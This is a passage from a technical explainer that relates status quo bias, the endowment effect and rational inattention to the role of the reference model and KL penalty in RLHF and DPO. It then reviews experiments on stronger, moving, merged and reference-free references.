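A status quo can also influence how much of something people choose. Students playing a water commissioner decided how much water a town should get in a drought. When the previous commissioner had allowed it 100,000 acre-feet, they gave it 153,000 on average, and when he had allowed it 300,000, they gave it 200,000. A difference of 200,000 acre-feet in the previous allocation moved the average decision by 47,000.

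### Employees who kept their old health plan

By 1986 Harvard offered its employees eight health plans, four of them introduced since 1980. Only about 3% of employees changed plans in a typical year. That alone doesn't show bias, since people may still like the plan they chose. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared long-standing members with new ones, who had no existing plan to keep. The table gives the share enrolled in Blue Cross/Blue Shield, the dominant plan in 1980.

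| Age | Joined in 1985 or 1986 | Joined before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

The gap is large at every age, but bias may not explain all of it. Blue Cross let members choose their own doctor, so a long-standing member could lose a familiar one by leaving, while a new employee had less to lose. When a cheaper version of the plan with the same choice of doctor appeared in 1985, 466 people moved to it from the standard version, more than the total number of plan changes in either of the next two years. This is consistent with members having stayed for fear of losing their doctor, but a familiar name and the effort of comparing unfamiliar plans could also explain it.

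The pension data are weaker evidence of status quo bias. University staff could change how they divided future contributions between a bond-based fund and a share fund every year at no cost, yet only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so, after an average of 12 years. But new members divided their money in much the same way as existing members, so there was little change in preferences that existing members had failed to act on. The clearest hint of inertia is that only one in three members thought their original choice had been informed.

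### Costs, misperceptions and commitments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser sorted the possible causes into three groups. In the first, keeping the status quo is rational, because switching may take money or effort, an untried alternative may turn out worse, or analysing the options again may take more time than it is worth. The second group consists of misperceptions, such as loss aversion and *anchoring*, in which people start from the current value and adjust it too little, as the water commissioners may have done. The third is psychological commitment. People want to justify what they have already spent, appear consistent, and avoid regret, which is sharper when harm results from acting than from doing nothing.

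They argued that rational costs could not explain the questionnaire results, because switching was free and students were told no more about the status quo than about the alternatives. They made an exception for a question about dividing a road-safety budget, where a student might reasonably assume that someone had chosen the current split for a good reason. They also found the bias in questions with no explicit gains or losses, such as a choice of car colour, and concluded that loss aversion was not the only cause.

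A later replication makes the rational explanations look stronger. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions in preregistered online studies with 311 and then 316 Americans. This is a different team from the one that studied algorithmic bias in RLHF. They calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They found the bias again for the safety budget, the inherited portfolio and a choice between academic jobs, but little or no sign of it for the car colour.

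Changing the colour of a car on order takes one call to the dealer and has a certain result. Taking a new job means moving house and learning what the colleagues are like only after accepting, and the replication team suggests that people may have imagined such costs even though the question did not mention them. The bias was strongest for the safety budget, where people could most easily take the status quo for somebody's considered judgment. Four questions that differ in many ways are weak evidence, but the pattern is roughly what we would expect if people were responding rationally to costs and limited information.

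### Owning a mug

Experiments with real objects leave less room for these explanations. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs that sold for \$6 to every other student in a Cornell class of 44 and let the rest bid for them. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but only one to four did in each of four successive markets. The median owner wanted \$5.25, while the median buyer would pay \$2.25 to \$2.75. This tendency to value a thing more once you own it is called the *endowment effect*.

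The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum. Over three markets they made 33 trades, exactly the number expected, so neither the effort of trading nor confusion about the rules can explain why so few mugs sold.

Another experiment separated reluctance to sell from reluctance to buy by adding "choosers", who did not own a mug and picked between a mug and cash at each price. They had the same options as the sellers, since both groups would leave with either a mug or money. The median seller valued the mug at \$7.12, the median chooser at \$3.12 and the median buyer at \$2.87, so nearly all of the gap between sellers and buyers came from sellers' unwillingness to give up the mug.

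Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Knetsch with mugs and chocolate bars. When students could choose either one, 56% took the mug. Among students who were given a mug and could swap it for chocolate, 89% kept it. Among those who were given chocolate, only 10% swapped it for a mug. If some students kept whatever they had and the rest chose as students did in the free choice, those who kept whatever they had made up 75% of the class given mugs and 82% of the class given chocolate, compared with 17% in the questionnaire.

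Students received the mugs by chance, so owning one didn't suggest it was worth keeping, and they could inspect a mug whether or not they owned it. Loss aversion therefore explains these results better than switching costs or limited information. Even so, Kahneman and colleagues describe the gap between owners' and buyers' prices as a true difference in preferences. If parting with a mug really is unpleasant, an owner who asks for more money is not making a mistake.

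### When defaults work

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets that compared opt-out with opt-in defaults, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. A check for missing studies suggested that, if anything, researchers had left large effects unpublished.

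Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, 10 were not significant and two were significantly negative, and sampling error explained almost none of this variation. Defaults worked better when people could see them as advice from whoever designed the choice, which Jachimowicz and colleagues call *endorsement*, or as the status quo, which they call *endowment*. Someone who follows a default because an expert probably chose it is using information, though whether this is wise depends on the expert.

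In four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021), defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer. If defaults worked only through loss aversion, extra time should make little difference. The result makes more sense if people rely on the default when they can't examine the options. White and colleagues also note that accounting for study characteristics in the meta-analysis reduced the unexplained variation by only 6.7%, so nobody can yet reliably predict when a default will work.

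### A status quo that rules options out

Dependence on a status quo need not make choices incoherent. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed a theory of rational choice that allows for the bias and includes ordinary choice as a special case. They developed it further in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013). In the later version, a person with status quo $x$ chooses from the available options $S$ by solving

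$$\max_{y\,\in\, S\,\cap\, Q(x)} U(y)$$

Here $U$ is an ordinary utility function, and $Q(x)$ is the set of options, including $x$ itself, that appeal to a person whose status quo is $x$. The status quo rules out some options but doesn't change how the person ranks the rest.

Suppose a worker values jobs by adding a score for pay to a score for free time, but won't consider a job that is worse than the present one on either. Job X scores 5 for pay and 5 for free time, job Y scores 9 and 4, and job Z scores 6 and 6. With no job, the worker takes Y, which has the highest total. With job X, the worker takes Z, because Y would mean less free time. For any one status quo, though, the choices are consistent, in that removing a job the worker would not have picked never changes which job the worker picks. Masatlioglu and Ok show that such a person need not display the endowment effect, so the common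 practice of treating that effect and status quo bias as one phenomenon is a mistake.

Preference training has the same kind of consistency. For a fixed reference model, the best policy ranks responses by a single score, $r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and changing the reference model changes the score. The main difference is that the reference model lowers the scores of most responses without ruling them out.

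### The same formula from costly attention

The closest formal match comes from a theory of attention. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) models a person who must pick one of $N$ options without knowing their payoffs, $v_1,\dots,v_N$. The person can first study the options in any way they like, but doing so subtracts λ times the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy, from their payoff. This reduction is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask.

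Let $P_i(v)$ be the probability that the person picks option $i$ when the payoffs are $v$, and let $P_i^0$ be the average of that probability over all the payoffs the person considers possible. $P^0$ is then the person's default, the chance of picking each option before studying any of them. The expected reduction in uncertainty equals the average KL divergence of $P(v)$ from $P^0$. Given the best default, the person's task for each set of payoffs is therefore to maximise

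$$\sum_i P_i(v)\,v_i \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(v)\,\|\,P^0\big]$$

This is the RLHF objective for a single prompt, with payoffs in place of rewards, λ in place of β and the default in place of the reference model. The solution has the same form too:

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

If attention is free, the person always picks the best option. The more it costs, the more closely the choice follows the default.

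When a person has no prior reason to favor any of the $N$ options, every default probability is $1/N$ and cancels out, so the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{v/\lambda}$. The entropy-only regularizer proposed to fix algorithmic bias leads to a rule of the same form. In the attention model, this rule applies only when all the options look equally promising in advance, but some strings of tokens look more promising than others.

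In the attention model, however, the person chooses the default to maximize their expected payoff minus a penalty for the information they gather. The best default must equal the average of the choices it leads to. Suppose that λ is 1, and that there is a 60% chance that option A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and a 40% chance of the reverse. The best default is then a 72% chance of picking A. With that default, the person picks A 87% of the time when it is better and 48% of the time when it is worse, which averages to 72% when weighted by the 60% and 40% chances.

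Suppose someone else sets the default for A at 10% and measures the penalty from there. The person picks A 23% of the time when it is better and 4% when it is worse, an average of 15%. The payoff minus the penalty drops from 0.64 to 0.47. This is less than the 0.60 the person could get by setting their own default and always picking A without studying anything.

A reference model is an imposed default of this kind. To pass the same test, it would have to be right on average before any preferences were collected. Training would then move the policy towards A for some possible sets of raters and away from A for others, with no net shift. The reference model fails if training reliably moves the policy in one direction.

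Changing the weight also has different effects in the two formulas. If λ doubles to 2 in the example, the best default for A rises from 72% to 91%, because a person who learns less should rely more on what they already believe. If a developer doubles β, the policy stays closer to the reference model, but the reference model does not improve.

### Where the KL penalty fits

The fact that choices fit a formula does not show what produced them. Matějka and McKay prove that, when there are at least three options, any set of choices that meets two consistency conditions fits their formula for some default and some payoffs. They also mention earlier work that linked entropy to the equal-default version by modeling a person trying to steady a trembling hand. In that model, the effort goes into control rather than into getting information.

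The KL penalty has the mathematical form of a switching cost. *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) describes a person who picks the option with the highest utility after subtracting a cost that depends on both the old option and the new one, and shows that this produces status quo bias. RLHF likewise subtracts a cost that depends on both the reference model and the policy. The KL penalty does not have the kink at the status quo that lets loss aversion keep people there.

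But somebody has to bear a real switching cost. A Harvard employee who changes plan may lose a doctor, whereas a chatbot's users lose nothing merely because its probabilities have moved since SFT. Developers introduced the penalty because reward models are fallible. That is a problem of limited information, so staying close to the reference model is sensible for as long as the information is poor. The person in the attention model spends attention to learn about the payoffs, but a developer who raises β learns nothing about the rewards. Collecting more comparisons would be the equivalent of studying the options, and a developer with a more reliable reward model could justify a smaller β.

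DPO also keeps the trained model close to the reference model in another way, which is closer to anchoring. Training usually stops with most of the reference model's wrong rankings still in place, much as the students moved only part of the way from the last commissioner's figure. It stops to avoid overfitting, a reason that would apply equally if the reference model's rankings were random.

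## Does a stronger or a moving reference model give better results?

A stronger reference model sometimes gives better results, and updating the reference during training usually does, but both have also made models worse. Most of the evidence comes from models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Another language model, usually a version of GPT-4, judged most of the answers.

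### A smaller β than usual

In 2024 Liu and colleagues (not the *Humanline* team) ran the first controlled study of the reference model in DPO. They started from two SFT models, mistral-7b (built on Mistral 7B) and tulu-2-7b (built on Llama 2), and used each as its own reference. They trained each model for three passes through UltraFeedback and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

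| β | mistral-7b score | Ranking accuracy | tulu-2-7b score | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | output broke down | 68.0% |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 used to train the Zephyr and Tulu 2 chat models. A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, also did best at 0.02. But the results are sensitive to β, since halving it from its best value lowered mistral-7b's score by almost 4 points and tulu-2-7b's by more than 2.

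Ranking accuracy kept rising after the scores started to fall, and it reached 68% in the run whose output broke down. Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise while scores fell late in their Pythia training. Liu and colleagues traced part of the damage to a few tokens whose probabilities changed enormously at low β. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, so answers grew longer. A drop of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely, and a penalty on whole responses does little to prevent such a drop.

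### Changing only the reference

Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference in the loss with a stronger model, keeping the starting weights and the data the same. The table gives the best score over five values of β for each new reference.

| Reference model | Its own score | mistral-7b after DPO | tulu-2-7b after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 | 10.46 |
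| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Mistral-7b did slightly worse with the strongest reference model than with itself as the reference. With the Mistral reference, tulu-2-7b scored lower after preference training than it had after SFT, and its output broke down when β was 0.1 or less.

The σ factor in the DPO gradient helps explain the effect of using a different reference. Suppose the policy's margin on two pairs is 0, and an outside reference has a margin of 5 on one and −5 on the other. With β at 1, the factors start at 0.993 and 0.007 instead of the usual one half. Training gives much more weight to the pair that the reference ranks correctly, until the policy's margin approaches or passes 5, and almost none to the other. With β at 0.01, the factors are 0.51 and 0.49, so the reference has little effect.

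At a large β, then, DPO partly copies the reference model's margins. This fits the Mistral result, where the best β with the stronger Mistral reference was 1, a hundred times the best value with self-reference, and mistral-7b finished just below the reference's own score. Much of the gain may therefore come from imitating a better model. At β = 0.01, where copying is weak, mistral-7b's scores with the three references were much closer, at 16.25, 17.18 and 15.37. The tulu-2-7b runs fit less well, since the Mistral reference broke that model even at β = 0.01.

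### Is the problem compatibility?

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base, and tulu-2-7b is based on Llama 2, a predecessor of Llama 3.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from only four combinations of model and reference, and in the "compatible" Llama pair, one model is ten times the size of the other and the two split text into different tokens. Liu and colleagues couldn't test the idea by measuring similarity, because estimates of the KL divergence between such models are too noisy. The gain for tulu-2-7b was only 0.71 points. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points on the same benchmark for models with scores in this range, so the gain could be chance.

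Experiments with several references at once point to a simpler cause. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, penalise the policy for its average KL divergence from $K$ reference models, with weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to 1. They replace the single reference in the DPO loss with a "virtual" one:

$$\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\right)^{-1}$$

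This is a weighted harmonic mean, so the smallest probability has the most influence. If two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of 20% and 2%, the virtual reference gives it 3.6%. The formula is the optimum of a lower bound on the objective. For fixed weights, the objective itself has a simple exact solution, although Le and colleagues use the bound because they consider an exact solution hard to derive. The weighted average of the log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_k)$ is the log-ratio of π to the references' weighted geometric mean, so the exact reference margin is the weighted average of the individual margins.

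Models from different families can give the same response log-probabilities that differ by hundreds, so under the harmonic mean one model can almost entirely determine the combined reference. Le and colleagues therefore clip each extra reference's log-probability to within about 10% of the one from the policy's starting model. They tested this on a small dataset with Llama 2 as the policy. DPO alone classified 54% of test pairs correctly. Without clipping, adding a second Llama lowered this to 51% and adding a Mistral model lowered it to 45%. With clipping, the second Llama raised it to 56% and the Mistral model raised it to 61%. Since clipping made the Mistral model the more helpful addition, the results suggest that the problem is more the scale of the probabilities than the difference in model family.

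The gains on larger tests were modest. With three references, the average over six general benchmarks was 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than with DPO. The accuracy figures should also be compared across methods with care, because Le and colleagues classify pairs by implied reward, and each method calculates that reward using its own reference.

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) found that using several references was usually worse than using one. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with seven references from five model families. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone in DPO, beat every multi-reference method. On UltraFeedback, only one multi-reference method did better than those six, and its margin was within the error bars. Le and colleagues' original method failed numerically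 there within five batches.

Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference matters little. They compare the reference to the zero in ridge regression, a statistical method that pulls estimates towards zero to keep them stable, although nobody believes zero is the right answer. However, their design makes this result more likely. They divide each log-probability by the response's length, which shrinks margins of tens of units to fractions of one, so the σ factor barely responds to the reference unless β is large. They also measured only ranking accuracy, on a very small model.

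### Using an already tuned copy

A developer can avoid mismatched model families by making the stronger reference from the model itself. Liu and colleagues tried this in an appendix. They trained the original mistral-7b SFT model again, using as the reference the version that DPO had raised to a score of 16.24. The best result was 16.75, a gain too small to distinguish from noise, and four of the five values of β gave scores below the reference's.

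In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a full method. They first train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO and keep the result as a "guiding" reference. They then train the original SFT model with DPO on the same data, using this reference. The method needs no outside model or extra data.

They explain the reference model as a way of weighting examples, with the σ factor as the weight on each pair. The guiding reference already has a large margin on pairs that the model learned well in the first run, so those pairs start with high weights. Pairs that the model failed to learn start with lower weights, whereas HyPO's clipping gives such pairs more weight.

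The guiding reference acts as a target, and falling short of it counts as a loss. On every pair where the first run improved the margin, the SFT model starts the second run with a smaller margin than the reference. Its implied rewards therefore rank the pair wrongly, even if its probabilities rank it correctly.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

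| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The second run scored higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. Extra training does not explain the gain on the two Llama models. Pan and colleagues also trained these models with two passes of ordinary DPO, and they scored 11.0 and 35.2, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 for Pre-DPO. The gains on Arena-Hard were less uniform. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 62.9 to 68.8, while the base version, with DPO as the first run, fell from 33.1 to 32.6.

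If the weighting explanation is right, a guiding reference should help most on pairs it was trained on. To test this, Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback in two and trained a guide on each half. On the first half, ordinary DPO scored 11.6, compared with 13.9 using the guide trained on the same half and 12.9 using the guide trained on the other half. On the second half, neither guide changed the score by more than 0.2 points. These results give the explanation some support but are not conclusive.

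### References that move during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference model during training. Their method is called TR-DPO, where TR stands for trust region, the range within which an optimiser's steps are considered reliable. It has two versions.

The *soft update* blends the policy's weights into the reference's weights after every training step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

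With α at 0.6, the original SFT model makes up 40% of the reference after one step, 16% after two and about 0.01% after ten, so the reference follows close behind the policy. The *hard update* keeps the reference fixed for τ steps and then replaces it with a copy of the policy. Humanline syncing works nearly the same way.

A hard update of the reference model restores strength to gradient updates that have faded. Suppose that β is 0.1, the reference margin on a pair is −20, and training has raised the policy margin to −5. The σ factor has dropped to 0.18, although the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. After the hard update, the reference margin is also −5, so the gain of 15 no longer counts as improvement and the factor returns to 0.5. The policy still needs to gain just over 5 to rank the pair correctly.

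Gorbatovski and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses and shifts it to text outside the dataset. They suspected that small σ factors make this decline hard to reverse. In a toy problem, updating the reference model reversed it for both DPO and IPO.

They also trained Llama-3-8B with α set to 0.8 or τ set to 32. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9.

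| Method | Base, fixed | Base, soft | Base, hard | Instruct, fixed | Instruct, soft | Instruct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The gains for the base model are probably smaller than they look. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from the SimPO paper instead of running those methods themselves. The HyPO paper reports 24.3% for ordinary DPO on Llama-3-Base, and with that baseline the gain is about 3 points instead of about 9.

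Results on the older Pythia models were mixed. On the 6.9-billion-parameter version, GPT-4 rated the hard update above ordinary DPO and the soft update below it, for both chat and summaries. Pan and colleagues point out a drawback of frequent updates, which push all the weights back towards one half. Rafailov and colleagues' model broke down when they removed the weights, so it is unclear why soft updates work as well as they do.

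In the more informative test, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B at several values of β, measured each model's KL divergence from the original SFT model, and had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts. At low divergence, fixed and moving references did equally well. As divergence grew, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference, and the moving reference reached a higher peak. Lowering β with a fixed reference allowed as much divergence but did not match that quality.

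### How small steps add up

An optimum that stays close to its reference can end up far from the original model if the reference keeps moving. Suppose that each round of training reaches the best policy and that the next round uses this policy as its reference. The first round multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and each later round multiplies by the same factor again. After $n$ rounds,

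$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{n r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad m_{\pi_n} = m_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{n\,\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)}{\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single run with β divided by $n$. In the earlier example, the SFT model gives A 10% of the time. Because 75% of raters prefer A and β is 1, each round triples the odds of A.

| Round | Share of A | KL divergence from the previous round | KL divergence from the SFT model |
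|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.07 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.03 | 2.07 |

No step has a KL divergence above 0.15, but the divergence between the starting and final models is 2.07, more than four times the sum of the steps, because KL divergences do not add up as distances do. The penalty now limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves overall. The model happens to match the raters' preferences after the third round and overshoots them after the fourth. With a 51% majority for A, the odds of A grow by only 4% a round, but A still becomes the more common response after 55 rounds. Repeatedly resetting the reference removes the SFT model's influence and eventually the minority's.

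Similarly, someone who has got used to a slightly higher rent judges the next increase against that rent, and may accept, in stages, a total increase they would have refused at the start.

Training seldom reaches the optimum of each round, so two methods with the same optimum can give different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a schedule that keeps the first reference and divides β by the round number. Both have the same optimum after every round. In RLHF, the schedule clearly beat a fixed β, but resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the last point where the reward model worked well, while a weaker penalty from the first reference lets the policy drift away from that point.

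### Resets in long reinforcement-learning runs

Training for reasoning models, where a program checks the answers, uses similar resets. With a fixed reference and β at 0.01, the standard objective subtracts 0.5 from the reward of a response whose log-probability has risen by 50. That is half the reward for a correct answer, if a correct answer earns 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that standard training of this kind stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated penalty outweighs the reward.

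ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, avoids this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same technique and also clears the optimiser's stored state at each reset. It keeps the penalty between resets because it steadies training and preserves variety in the output.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason for resets. They measure a model by the average number of samples it needs to produce a best response. In their example, the starting model needs at most six. Plain policy-gradient training makes the best response exponentially rare before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. A KL penalty from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy approach the optimum is also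 too weak to keep the best response from becoming rare. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and the policy can still reach the optimum over several rounds. The collapse is a worst case, and the guarantees cover a simplified model that learns only a final layer on top of fixed features.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the best model so far as the reference. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty until its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, peaked and began to fall. They then made the peak checkpoint the reference and resumed training from it with KL penalties of various strengths (β). A β of 0.1 or less only delayed the decline, and a β of 1 stopped both the decline and further progress. Measuring the penalty from the original base model led to rapid deterioration.

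A better reference was therefore not enough while the KL penalty stayed the same. A policy can drop most of the reference's ways of solving problems and still incur little penalty. ARMOR removes the penalty. Instead, it adds one correct solution from the reference to each group of training samples and optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference rather than the policy alone.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.1% to 43.0% after 200 further steps, and on Qwen3-8B it rose from 37.0% to 48.1% after 220. Huang, Wu and colleagues also used AIME 2024 to pick the checkpoints, which inflates those figures, but accuracy on AIME 2025 rose too, from 15.2% to 18.1% and, on Qwen3-8B, from 28.1% to 34.5%. Resetting the reference every 80 to 160 steps gave higher peaks than keeping it fixed. When they started from a checkpoint whose performance had already declined, ARMOR reversed the decline but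 reached a lower peak, so the quality of the reference still mattered.

### Errors that pass to the next reference

A reset also carries the policy's faults into the new reference model. In 2021, OpenAI's book-summarising team stopped using the previous round's model as the reference after reinforcement learning had made that model's output less varied.

The same risk arises in *iterative DPO*. In each round, the current policy writes new responses, a judge or reward model picks the better and worse ones, and DPO trains on these pairs with the previous round's policy as the reference. Suppose a wrong label in round one moves the policy margin on a pair from 0 to −20, and round two has the right label. With β at 0.1 and the original reference, the σ factor starts at 0.88 and is still 0.5 when the margin returns to 0. With round one's policy as the reference, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12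 by the time the margin returns to 0. Because the new reference already contains the error, correcting it counts as a large gain and the updates shrink early.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of training on Llama-3.2-3B and deliberately flipped some of the labels. Their method uses a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far, including the SFT model, as the reference instead of the latest policy. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4.1 nano.

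| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, it improved once and then got worse, as expected if errors build up. But each round also brought newly flipped labels and responses from a changed policy, so the decline alone can't show that the reference carried errors from one round to the next. The merged reference is better evidence of this because it gave higher scores on the same schedule.

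But the merged reference also gained 6.9 points when no labels were wrong, compared with 8.7 points when 10% of labels were flipped. So most of its benefit must come from something other than protection against bad labels, perhaps from the pull of earlier models that had not yet over-specialised. In small controlled tests in *ADPO* (Wang, 2025), a moving reference did 5% to 11% better than a fixed one in three of four noisy settings where the model learned online. These results also count against a simple rule that noisy data call for a fixed reference.

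## Can preference training do without a reference model?

Preference training on stored pairs can do without a reference model. Well-tuned reference-free methods score about as well as DPO, and sometimes better. They still measure improvement against a baseline, but that baseline is no longer the starting model. They also need other ways to control length and keep the text fluent. Training without a reference is much less reliable when the policy generates its own responses and a learned reward model scores them. Dropping the KL penalty causes fewer problems when a program can check the answers.

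### Deleting the reference from DPO

Taking the reference margin out of the DPO loss leaves, for one pair,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\pi)$$

A *uniform* reference model, which gives every possible response the same probability, would produce the same loss, because its reference margin is zero on every pair. If there are $N$ possible responses, the policy's KL divergence from that model is

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}] = \log N - H(\pi)$$

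where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. Since $\log N$ is constant, penalising the policy for moving away from the uniform model is the same as rewarding it for entropy. Liu and colleagues, who also varied β and the reference model in DPO, prove the equivalence by repeating DPO's derivation with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\pi$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry model as before.

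A reference-free loss of this kind measures each pair's policy margin from zero, where both responses are equally probable. With β at 0.1, a pair with a margin of −20 starts with a loss of 2.13 and a pair with a margin of +20 starts at 0.13, whereas DPO starts both at 0.69. Updates on a wrongly ranked pair stay strong until the policy ranks it correctly, which prevents premature satisfaction.

However, equal probability is a poor baseline when the two responses differ in length. If each token has a probability of one half, 100 extra tokens lower a response's log-probability by 69. When raters preferred the longer response, the loss counts that whole gap as an error, and training has to raise the longer response's probability enormously to close it. In DPO, the reference model's log-probability also falls with length, so much of the effect cancels.

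Liu and colleagues tested removing the reference model on mistral-7b, using the best β they found for each loss. They also tried a reward based on the probability of the prompt given the response. By Bayes' rule, this amounts to using a language model that hasn't seen the prompt as the reference, and they used the SFT model without the prompt. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the SFT model scored 7.57.

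| Reference in the loss | Best β | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| None (uniform) | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

The model trained without a reference ranked the most pairs correctly, but its answers were twice as long as the DPO model's and it scored 3.4 points lower. Using a reference that ignored the prompt was enough to bring the length close to DPO's, but it raised the score by less than a point.

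The reference-free loss worked best with β = 100. At that value, the optimal policy would make a response only 1% more probable than one whose reward is lower by 1. That policy would mostly write nonsense, as the models trained with Xiao and colleagues' entropy-only regularizer sometimes did. The trained model wrote fluent answers because it started from a fluent model and training stopped far from the optimum. The large β helps keep the model far from the optimum, since the σ factor on a pair falls below 0.01 by the time the policy margin reaches 0.05.

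### SimPO's length correction and target margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, corrected for length directly by averaging each response's log-probability over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

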